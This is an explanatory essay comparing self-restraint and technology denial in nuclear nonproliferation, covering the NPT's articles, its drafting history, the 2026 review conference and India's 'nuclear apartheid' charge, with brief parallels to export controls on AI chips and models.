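# Giving Up a Technology versus Denying It to Others: Nonproliferation, Export Controls and AI

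## What separates giving up a technology from denying it to others

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop the spread of dangerous weapons and the materials and know-how needed to make them. It developed around nuclear weapons after 1945 and later expanded to chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. More recently, governments and researchers have applied the idea to advanced artificial intelligence, where it usually means export controls on AI chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

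Self-restraint and denial both occur in all these fields. Self-restraint is an actor's decision not to develop, build, deploy or expand a technology that it could have. Denial is an attempt by one or more actors to keep others from obtaining a technology, its parts or the knowledge behind it. A single policy can contain both, but self-restraint restricts the actor that chooses it, while denial is meant to restrict others.

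With self-restraint, the party that makes the decision is also the one that goes without the technology. The National Academies' *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a US survey from the mid-1980s, gives the example of Sweden, which built up the technical means for a bomb, debated a weapons program in the 1960s and concluded that one would harm its own security. By deciding against the program, Sweden gave up a military option of its own.

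With denial, the supplier decides and the would-be buyer goes without. The buyer faces delay or the expense of building a substitute, and the supplier loses sales. Nobody has measured the supplier's losses well. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, cites estimates for the United States ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of GDP. Denial can also harm bystanders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

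Some cases fall between the two. The United States has barred its own firms from selling voice-print analyzers to governments that jail dissidents, although other countries sold them. Such a rule does little to keep the device from those governments. It is meant to keep American companies out of the business, which makes it closer to self-restraint.

### The vocabulary of proliferation

Denial works mainly against horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to states that did not have it. It is less effective against vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, because a country with a mature weapons industry does not need foreign suppliers to build more warheads. Its arsenal shrinks only if it chooses to reduce it, alone or by agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, addresses both kinds of proliferation. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon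 states the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Most of what exporters control is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology shows why this is a problem. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Civilian power programs can use both processes, and operators could generally modify a plant that makes reactor fuel to produce weapons material instead.

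The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) addresses that overlap with safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Non-nuclear members of the NPT must accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2013) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states take part voluntarily and that inspectors see only a tiny fraction of their plants.

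In a supplier group, exporting states informally agree on lists of goods to control and on conditions of sale. Casey counts four such groups, covering nuclear goods; chemical and biological materials; missiles; and conventional arms together with dual-use goods. None is legally binding, and critics call them cartels.

### Four combinations

Whether a state has a weapon and whether it helps others toward one are separate questions, so four positions are possible.

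| | Denies others the means | Shares the means |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgoes the weapon** | Canada and Japan, as members of a nuclear supplier group | West Germany, selling nuclear plants to Brazil in the 1970s |
| **Keeps the weapon** | The United States and the Soviet Union, as nuclear suppliers | The Soviet Union, helping China's early nuclear program |

Keeping a technology while denying it to others is the oldest nuclear policy. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it banned the export of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. It had also offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place all nuclear materials and facilities under international ownership. The ban was to hold until other countries agreed to the plan, which they never did.

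Canada has no nuclear weapons, so a Canadian official who refuses to sell an enrichment plant is not protecting a Canadian arsenal. But the United States protects Canada and Japan with its nuclear weapons, so going without a bomb is a smaller sacrifice for them than for a state with no such ally.

West Germany had already renounced nuclear weapons when it agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing plants. The sale was not hypocritical, but sales like it convinced many governments that suppliers were exporting nuclear technology too freely. States also change position, as Canada did. It supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and within a few years it was following stricter guidelines shared by supplier countries.

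A state can keep a technology and share it with others. Ford (2025), in *"Type A" versus "Type B" Proliferation Risk*, names Soviet help to China and China's later help to Pakistan. Christopher Ford, who formerly ran nonproliferation policy at the US State Department, regards such cases as departures from a general pattern in which the great powers saw reasons to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

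### Will and bottlenecks

Self-restraint depends on a state's willingness to hold back, which outsiders have trouble judging. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Such decisions leave few traces, so observers later tend to assume that the technology was never feasible or that the state would have raced for it given a chance. Maas grants that the motives were mixed. Cost and bureaucratic infighting ended some projects, and real worry about risk or treaty commitments ended a few. The count is therefore good evidence that states often stop, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

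A promise to stop can also be false. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, noted in the Taipei Times (2005) that Libya belonged to the NPT while it pursued a covert weapons program. Safeguards make such deception harder, but they track material, not the intentions behind it, which can change. In the 1980s the National Academies judged that 20 to 30 countries had most of the technical capability for a bomb. Japan and West Germany could have built one at short notice, but their own conviction and legal promises held them back. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for AI: a state that slows its own development alone risks falling behind rivals, so lasting restraint of almost any kind implies international verification.

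Denial depends instead on a bottleneck, a good that the target needs and cannot get elsewhere. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, all without direct American assistance. President Eisenhower had already moved away from denial in December 1953, when he began to offer civilian nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards and a pledge against military use. The National Academies concluded that technical controls "can delay but not prevent" a determined state.

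How long denial delays a technology depends on the suppliers. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* sorts cases by how much of the supply chain the denying countries control and how well they cooperate. Controls on encryption in the 1990s had neither advantage and achieved very little. Nuclear controls had both, but India, Pakistan and North Korea still built bombs, so Goswami overstates the case in crediting these controls with making "complete technological isolation" possible. Casey makes the more modest claim that a control shrinks the supply and may raise the price even when other sellers exist. Controls may also lead buyers to make the product themselves. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict export rules had encouraged foreign space industries, including those of allies, although some analysts dispute the finding.

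Denying a country a technology can weaken its willingness to forgo it. Opponents of the American nuclear export rules of the 1970s argued that a refusal could make a state more determined to develop the technology itself, without inspections. The argument for refusing anyway is that delay gives the state's motive time to fade, as it did in Sweden. Which effect is stronger depends on why the state wanted the technology, and an exporter seldom knows that when it receives the order.

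### Keeping a technology rare, or keeping a lead

Governments deny technology to others for two reasons. One is to keep it rare, because every new owner adds danger. The other is to stay ahead of a particular rival.

Rival states can share an interest in keeping a technology rare. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the NPT in the middle of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, argues that they cooperated because more nuclear states would have diluted their power and increased the risk of accident or miscalculation. By this account, a great power that keeps the bomb rare reduces those risks and also protects its own advantage over smaller states.

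The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to protect their lead over the Soviet bloc and China by keeping strategic goods from them. Until 1972 its rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. The rules on China loosened as the United States courted it as a partner against the Soviet Union, even though the listed goods were still as useful to an army as before. By 1983 CoCom classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country". CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and concentrated on a handful of states such as Iran and North Korea.

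Today's supplier groups inherited that narrower purpose. The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf told a US congressional commission that, with rare exceptions, they have no mandate or legal authority to deal with great-power competition (*Kevin Wolf Testimony*, 2021). Washington's own purposes have since widened, and by 2023 they clearly included strategic objectives specific to China and Russia, according to Wolf's testimony before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee (2023). AI policy includes both kinds of aim. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states cooperate to keep dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, which is an argument for keeping those capabilities rare. American chip controls on China have more to do with keeping a lead.

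A state that wants to keep a technology rare can deny it to others and also give it up itself without defeating that aim. If the state instead wants to protect a lead, giving up the technology would defeat its purpose, unless the lead belongs to an ally.

### The hypocrisy charge

States denied a technology often reply that the states restricting it do not accept the same restriction. They argue that a state may impose on others only the limits it would accept in like circumstances, that the states running nonproliferation do not accept those limits, and that the rule therefore binds nobody. This conclusion can mean that the rule is wrong and should not exist, that it is a good rule but distributes its burdens unfairly, or that it is harder to enforce because people who resent it will not help. The charge itself has three versions, which do not all support the same conclusion.

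The most familiar complaint is about unequal possession. Under the NPT, five states may have nuclear weapons and the rest may not. Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, rejects this complaint almost entirely. Ford argues that nuclear weapons threaten the survival of civilization, so avoiding catastrophe matters more than how the weapons are distributed, and arming more countries in the name of equality would make matters worse. Ford adds that critics who call nuclear weapons useless can hardly call it a grave injustice to be without them. Nye instead defends the rule on the ground that a new arsenal creates risks for third parties as well as for its owner, and third parties are entitled to refuse those risks.

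This is a good answer to the claim that the rule is wrong, because if each new nuclear state raises the danger, it does so even if those objecting are hypocrites. To show that the rule is wrong, critics would need evidence that proliferation makes the world safer because nobody dares attack a nuclear state. Nye calls this view the "porcupine theory" and replies that it assumes perfect rationality, while real governments have accidents.

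But Ford claims too much about fairness. A rule can prevent a disaster and still put the burden on the wrong people. For Tannenwald, the inequality between states with the bomb and states without it was tolerable because it had a principled basis, which was that it was supposed to be temporary. Nye's conditions are that the weapons serve only self-defense and help preserve the independence of all states, and that their owners take special steps to reduce the prospect of use and cut arsenals as politics permits. Those are mostly acts of self-restraint, so on this account the fairness of denying the bomb to others depends on what its owners do with their own.

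States that have already given up nuclear weapons complain of unequal access when suppliers refuse them civilian technology that others have. In 2013 South Korea wanted the United States to lift a ban on its enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which the United States allowed Japan to do. "That's just unfair given our relationship," said Hahm Chaibong, who headed a Seoul research institute. Defenders of flexible rules reply that only discrimination among "parties similarly situated" is unfair, and that nobody would sell a research reactor to Libya on the terms offered to Japan. That principle is sound, but it does little to justify treating South Korea and Japan differently, since both are close American allies without the bomb. The United States could cite South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, though by 2013 that was more than thirty years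 in the past. The complaint therefore has force, but it does not show that limits on enrichment and reprocessing are a mistake, because Japan could remove the inequality by closing its own plants.

A different complaint is that exceptions are made selectively. India never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rules so that India could buy civilian nuclear goods. Iran, a member of the treaty, faced pressure over its enrichment program. People who object to this usually want the rule applied more strictly, so their objection hardly shows that the rule is wrong. The waiver had some merit, since India put its civilian facilities under safeguards, and the head of the IAEA supported it. But India kept its arsenal and remained free to enlarge it.

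The damage to enforcement is easiest to trace here. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. Its delegate blamed the "discriminatory waiver", but also complained in the same statement that India's stockpile would outgrow Pakistan's, and that fear alone might have been enough. Ford expects more pressure for exceptions as democracies such as South Korea and Poland feel less sure of American protection. Western governments that once opposed every new nuclear program may want to make exceptions for a friend, and governments that defended Iran's right to produce fissile material may object when an American ally claims the same right.

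## The Non-Proliferation Treaty joins both kinds of restraint

Most complaints about nuclear double standards concern the NPT, which has 191 members and eleven short articles. The table sorts the articles that matter most here, based on the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

| Article | Content | Who it applies to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
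| I | No transfer of nuclear weapons, no help in acquiring them | The five nuclear-weapon states | Denial |
| II | No making or acquiring nuclear weapons | All other members | Self-restraint |
| III | Safeguards at home | All members except the five | A check on self-restraint |
| III | No nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards | All members | Conditional denial |
| IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty to share it | All members | Access |
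| VI | Negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members | A promise to negotiate self-restraint |
| IX | The 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states | All members | Decides who has which duties |
| X | Withdrawal, and a vote on extension after 25 years | All members | Limits on how long the duties last |

Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", so the United States could not give a bomb even to Britain. Its ban on helping others make them covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may help Britain design warheads. Article I does not require any of the five to give up its own weapons.

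Under Article II, all other members give up nuclear weapons and agree not to accept help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so a member can enrich uranium for reactor fuel, and come close to having a weapon, without clearly breaking the article.

Under Article III, the IAEA uses safeguards to check that promise. The article also requires every member, including Canada and Japan as well as the United States, to refuse to sell nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. A buyer can end this denial by accepting inspectors. But the condition covers only the material involved, so a country outside the treaty could buy fuel for one inspected plant while running another without inspections. Suppliers later wrote stricter export guidelines of their own.

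Article IV recognizes that all members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", as long as they respect Articles I and II, and commits them to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. It mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, so a buyer can argue that the right covers both, and a supplier can answer that "possible" leaves room to refuse. Article V, now obsolete, promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbors.

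Article VI requires every member, including those without nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target, and no inspector checks compliance.

Article IX opens the treaty to all states but classes them as nuclear or non-nuclear by the 1967 cutoff. India tested after the cutoff and has always refused to sign. It could join only by disarming, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

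### How the negotiators arrived at this mix

The treaty began as a more modest proposal from Ireland. In 1958 the Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN to study the dangers of more states getting nuclear weapons. He then urged nuclear states to stop giving the weapons to others, and other states not to make them. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history, the immediate worry was the United States' deployment of nuclear artillery in Europe under "dual key" arrangements, in which American forces kept the warheads and allied forces held the guns.

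Aiken did not want to make the deal conditional on superpower disarmament. He argued that the world had lived with the superpowers' arsenals for some years, while any new nuclear state could set off an unplanned war. Small countries therefore had their own reasons to accept the rule, whatever the great powers did.

The United States was one of the first governments to object on grounds of fairness. In 1960 American officials asked how Ireland could expect other countries to forgo nuclear weapons if those that had them would not end their own build-up. According to the lecture notes, the United States actually objected to protect its plan for a NATO fleet of submarines with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union saw the motive and switched to supporting the Irish text.

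Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, traces both articles to a policy of not giving nuclear weapons to other countries, which Washington and Moscow had each adopted unilaterally at the start of the nuclear age. The policy weakened in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union promised to help China and the United States considered sharing weapons with allies. Article I turned an existing practice into law, which helps explain why the two rivals could agree on it.

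In 1961 Sweden proposed that the UN ask governments under what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons. Of the 62 that replied, most wanted particular neighbors or their whole region to make the same promise. A smaller number, including Italy, asked for a halt to the superpowers' build-up.

By 1965 the demand for concessions from the superpowers was much stronger. Eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, now Egypt) drafted a compromise between American and Soviet texts. On 19 November the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 2028, which set five principles for the treaty. The treaty should have no loopholes, embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations", be a step toward disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave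 states free to create regional nuclear-free zones.

Delegates disagreed about what would count as balance, according to Shaker (2016), a detailed history of the negotiations. The Congolese delegate thought the nuclear powers should stop making weapons and start destroying their stockpiles. Nigeria's delegate wanted them to give non-nuclear states "the reasonable price" they asked, by which the delegate meant mainly security. Pakistan, which abstained, argued that stopping new nuclear states was urgent and should not wait for disarmament, and the United States held nearly the same view. Guinea also abstained, but because it believed the nuclear powers merely wanted to legalize their monopoly. The eight sponsors were divided too. In their memorandum, they asked for a ban on the spread of weapons to be "coupled with or followed by" steps toward disarmament, wording that covered both those who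 wanted both at once and those willing to wait.

The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the treaty between themselves. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the UN yearbook's account of 1967, describes the identical drafts they submitted that August. Articles I and II were essentially final. Article III was blank because the two countries had not agreed on inspections, and disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention.

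Other governments spent the following months trying to add the missing balance. Mexico asked to move the disarmament pledge out of the preamble, and it became Article VI. Britain proposed a conference after five years to review progress on the preamble's aims as well as the binding articles, and Article VIII now provides for this. Italy wanted a treaty of limited duration and got a vote after 25 years on whether to extend it. Romania failed to win a commitment to specific cuts, or a promise in the treaty that nuclear powers would never use their nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them. Sweden proposed gradually extending safeguards to the nuclear powers' civilian plants, but the final text does not require this. Brazil and India wanted the right to build their own peaceful nuclear explosives, but Article V offered them only the use of explosives built by other countries.

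Sixty-two states signed the treaty on the first day, 1 July 1968, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Some states were reluctant. *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a National Security Archive collection of American documents, shows that Italy was unhappy about its "second-class status" and Australia was worried about security in the Western Pacific. The non-nuclear states had obtained a promise of talks, regular reviews and a right to withdraw, while their own duties were specific and subject to inspection.

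### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

Non-aligned diplomats argued that a non-proliferation treaty that left existing arsenals alone was lopsided, because building a ten-thousandth warhead was proliferation just as much as building a country's first. In 1966 India's representative, V. C. Trivedi, told the General Assembly that the dangers of spread "pale into the background" beside the arms race, which Trivedi described as proliferation by the nuclear powers themselves. The superpowers could already destroy the world several times over, and they were still miniaturizing warheads and improving missiles. The same idea underlies the terms "horizontal" proliferation, for the spread of weapons to new countries, and "vertical" proliferation, for the growth of existing arsenals.

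Trivedi's claim differed from Nigeria's because it rejected the idea that one side should compensate the other for its sacrifice. "Nobody wants any compensation," Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which was negotiating the treaty in Geneva. In Trivedi's view, a halt to weapons production was part of non-proliferation itself and should bind everyone. The argument also suited India, which was keeping its own nuclear option open.

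A strategic theory of the period, "finite deterrence", supported the argument. Under this theory, a country needs only enough warheads to destroy an enemy's main cities, and any more are wasteful, provoke rivals and make accidents more likely. But the theory implied a problem for non-proliferation, because if a few bombs were enough to deter a great power, small countries had a good reason to want them.

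The frame draws attention to the danger that existing arsenals can grow even if no new country acquires the bomb, which Articles I to III do nothing to prevent. Haass used it this way in *The Other Proliferation* in 2024, warning that China, Russia and the United States were upgrading their forces to act with impunity. But the frame is a much less reliable measure of risk. One more warhead in an arsenal of thousands probably adds less danger than the first in a country with an untested chain of command and a frightened neighbor, which was essentially Aiken's point.

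Nuclear sharing does not fit the frame. When the United States stations bombs in an allied country for that country's aircraft to deliver in a war, no new state owns a weapon and no arsenal grows, but more armed forces prepare to use nuclear weapons. In 1965 the Soviet Union wanted to treat any share in the ownership, use or control of nuclear weapons through an alliance as proliferation. The treaty's final text bans transferring the weapons or "control" over them, and the United States kept control of its bombs. Alberque (2017), a study of how the superpowers negotiated Articles I and II, finds that they settled on wording compatible with NATO's arrangements. In practice, US control could be weak. US congressional investigators once found German aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, fueled and ready to take off.

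The count also leaves out latent capability, meaning the skills and plants to build a bomb quickly. If a country goes from being ten years away from a weapon to ten weeks away, it still has no weapon, so the change counts as neither kind of proliferation. Aiken warned in 1959 that governments with power reactors, which produce plutonium, would find it harder to resist domestic pressure for a bomb. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* argues that latency mattered less during the Cold War, when two superpowers led most of the countries concerned and neither wanted more nuclear states. If so, leaving out latency has become a more serious omission as alliances have loosened.

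Vertical proliferation is supposed to include better weapons as well as more of them, but people usually measure it by counting warheads, which misses changes in quality. A state can retire half its stockpile and make the rest faster and more accurate, which may leave its rivals less safe. Other improvements, such as locks that prevent unauthorized use, make rivals safer.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation", which experts borrowed from biology, badly distorts nuclear history. Cells multiply by themselves, but governments decide whether to build bombs, and most of those that considered it stopped. Before the treaty, American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. The term "vertical proliferation" does not correct this bias, because it applies the same metaphor to the great powers' arsenals.

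### The dispute over Article VI

Members still disagree about how Article VI relates to the rest of the treaty. Many describe a bargain in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb and the five agreed to disarm. Egypt's delegate argued along these lines in 1966, warning that if some countries renounced the weapon while others kept their stockpiles indefinitely, the stockpiles would remain an "incitement" to acquire one. The lawyer Daniel Joyner defended a version of this view in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), criticizing the nuclear powers for putting non-proliferation above the treaty's other aims. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, expressed a similar view in May 2026, telling reporters that "non-proliferation and disarmament are two sides of the same coin" and that the five were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises regardless, according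 to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Others read Article VI as a separate and modest duty. Ford argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that it requires members to pursue negotiations in good faith, but not to succeed. The wording supports Ford, since the verb is "pursue" and no clause makes Article II depend on Article VI. The drafting history is less helpful to either side. NuclearPolicy101 argues that the negotiators began by fearing the spread of weapons and ended by fearing the arms race, and that the treaty contains provisions from both periods that do not fit together well.

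In 1996 the International Court of Justice went further than Ford would. The General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" talks on nuclear disarmament, which the court described as an obligation to achieve a precise result. The opinion is advisory, and the Assembly had not asked about disarmament, so governments that prefer the narrower reading have kept it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sought a binding ruling by suing nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and the court dismissed all three without deciding whether any of those states had broken a duty to negotiate.

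Even on the court's reading, a failure to disarm does not necessarily release anyone from Article II. General treaty law allows a state to suspend its duties under some treaties when another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. But a country that renounces the bomb makes that promise to its neighbors as well as to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. If Egypt suspended Article II because the United States had not disarmed, the states most exposed would be other non-nuclear countries in the Middle East, which had not breached the treaty. Article X also allows a state to withdraw from the treaty if it gives advance notice and explains its reasons.

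The best reading is therefore that Article VI is a real obligation that members can breach, but that a breach does not suspend the promise not to build bombs. Nakamitsu's warning is more plausible as a prediction of how governments will behave than as a statement of law, and the prediction needs to be tested against evidence.

### Warheads and promises since 1970

The study guide publisher Fiveable puts the peak of the American and Soviet arsenals at roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the world total at about 12,240 in January 2025, including some 2,600 retired warheads. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths, but the timing suggests that Article VI had little to do with it. Arsenals grew for about fifteen years after the treaty took effect, and the deep cuts came as the Cold War ended, through agreements between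 Washington and Moscow and decisions each made alone. China has since been expanding its arsenal, to about 600 warheads by the same institute's estimate.

On 11 May 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, a decision Article X had left to them. Non-nuclear states thereby gave up their main leverage, the option of letting the treaty lapse. In return they received a set of disarmament principles, stronger reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Tannenwald argues that the treaty's inequality was tolerable because it was temporary. The extension made that argument harder to sustain, because the non-nuclear states' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons no longer had an end date and the five nuclear states had never had a deadline for disarming.

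The next two agreed texts were more specific. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. In 2010 all members adopted a 64-point action plan that included faster progress on disarmament. Neither text contained a timetable. A UN General Assembly resolution reaffirmed that both sets of commitments, along with those of 1995, remain valid "until all their objectives are achieved". The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a paper from twelve countries including Japan, Germany and Mexico, notes that the treaty has no specific mechanism to hold anyone accountable for disarmament. The paper proposes that the five report regularly, giving actual numbers of warheads and launchers.

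New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. For the first time since 1972, the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits.

Many non-nuclear states had already lost patience. In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same rule to every country, and its ban on hosting covers nuclear sharing. In late 2020, shortly before it took effect, the General Assembly voted 130 to 42, with 14 abstentions, to urge all states to join, according to a United Nations summary. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty answers the complaint about unequal possession in principle, but in practice it binds countries that were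 already practicing self-restraint. Its supporters hope to make the weapons disreputable over time.

Falk, an international lawyer, makes the more radical argument that the NPT approach works against disarmament. The cuts to nuclear arsenals after the Cold War are evidence against this, because they took place with the NPT in force, but the years since 2010 fit his argument better.

### The 2026 review conference

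Members met in New York for four weeks, ending on 22 May 2026, to review the treaty and agree on next steps. The conference works by consensus. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to make agreement easier by cutting the text from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the fifth, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

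It failed mainly over one sentence. The first draft discussed Iran at length, including undeclared nuclear material, findings that the country had broken its safeguards obligations, and the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The last draft kept only one paragraph on Iran, which included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the line, but Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned the United States and Israel for attacking facilities under IAEA safeguards.

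Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it remains a member. The word "never" went further because it would still apply if Iran left the treaty, as Article X gives every member the right to do. The sentence would also have named Iran in a text from which Viet had removed most references to individual states. Many Western governments, however, had wanted stronger language about Iran's safeguards record, and the American delegate pointed out that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

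Viet concluded there was no consensus and never put the document forward. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept it and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their allies to eliminate nuclear arsenals a "manifest violation" of the treaty.

The disarmament section had lost much of its content by then. Between the first draft and the last, delegates removed or weakened passages on:

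- the urgency of nuclear disarmament, and the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession;
- the modernization and expansion of arsenals;
- a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and legally binding assurances to non-nuclear states;
- a successor to New START;
- a halt to producing material for bombs, and the closure or conversion of the plants that make it.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments while accusing one another over their arsenals. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, adds that they forced out any promise to begin disarmament negotiations or hold urgent discussions. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, but the drafts support the main point. The final version asked the five for "constructive dialogue" that "could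 facilitate future arms control discussions". Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) contrasts this wording with Article VI, which the five had already accepted and which has required negotiations since 1970.

They did not get everything they wanted, since despite American opposition a large majority kept a passage supporting the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Other cuts came from narrower disputes. Two paragraphs, one on North Korea's weapons and one on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, were apparently cut because Russia objected. Language about nuclear sharing was also cut, after several Western European governments defended the practice as compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

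The debate also exposed a weakness in a duty to negotiate: each party can blame another for the absence of talks. The United States said that it had proposed talks among all five and that all five had responsibilities under Article VI. China replied that this was an attempt to shift the burden from the country with the largest arsenal, and that it was not interested. Russia offered to respect New START's limits for one more year and regretted that the United States had not accepted. Kimball suggests that all five freeze the number of their long-range launchers, which would at least give them a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

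The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to language about the occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant. Disarmament was not the immediate cause of any of the three failures. In 2026 the non-nuclear states had been willing to settle for very little on disarmament. Ireland, writing for a group that included Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that they had shown considerable flexibility and had expected more in return from the five nuclear-weapon states.

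The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document. The next review conference will take place in 2031, twenty-one years after members last agreed on a set of disarmament steps.

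## India and the charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India took part in the talks that produced the NPT, refused to sign it and later built nuclear weapons. Indian officials gave the complaint about unequal possession its best-known name, "nuclear apartheid", after South Africa's former system of racial segregation. India then became the only country outside the treaty to receive an exception to the nuclear export rules, and Pakistan now makes much the same complaint about India.

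### The complaint at Geneva

India's grievance is older than the Nonproliferation Treaty. In 1956, at the conference that drafted the IAEA's statute, the physicist Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic program, warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) shows that India was also protecting its own nuclear option. India opposed an American proposal to let the agency set how much plutonium each country could keep, and it argued successfully against inspections of natural uranium.

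When talks on the NPT opened in 1965, India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the proposed rules to a drinking ban imposed by a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who was himself a drunkard. The halt to weapons production that Trivedi wanted was more modest than this comparison suggests. He told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in June 1967 that a halt was not disarmament, because it would not reduce anybody's stockpile. He also resented the "insidious and mischievous" suggestion that a country opposed to a discriminatory treaty must want the bomb. China had just exploded a hydrogen bomb, and India still had a policy of not building weapons.

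Trivedi often gets credit for the phrase "nuclear apartheid", as in Firstpost's *Nuclear Security Summit*. But IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from a defense institute in New Delhi, attributes "atomic apartheid" to another Indian delegate, M. A. Husain, and identifies the 1967 and 1968 meetings where he spoke. Husain was objecting to a US proposal that nuclear powers sell other countries the service of peaceful nuclear explosions but keep the explosives to themselves, rather than to the treaty as a whole. The phrase therefore began as a complaint about unequal access to a technology and only later came to describe unequal possession of weapons.

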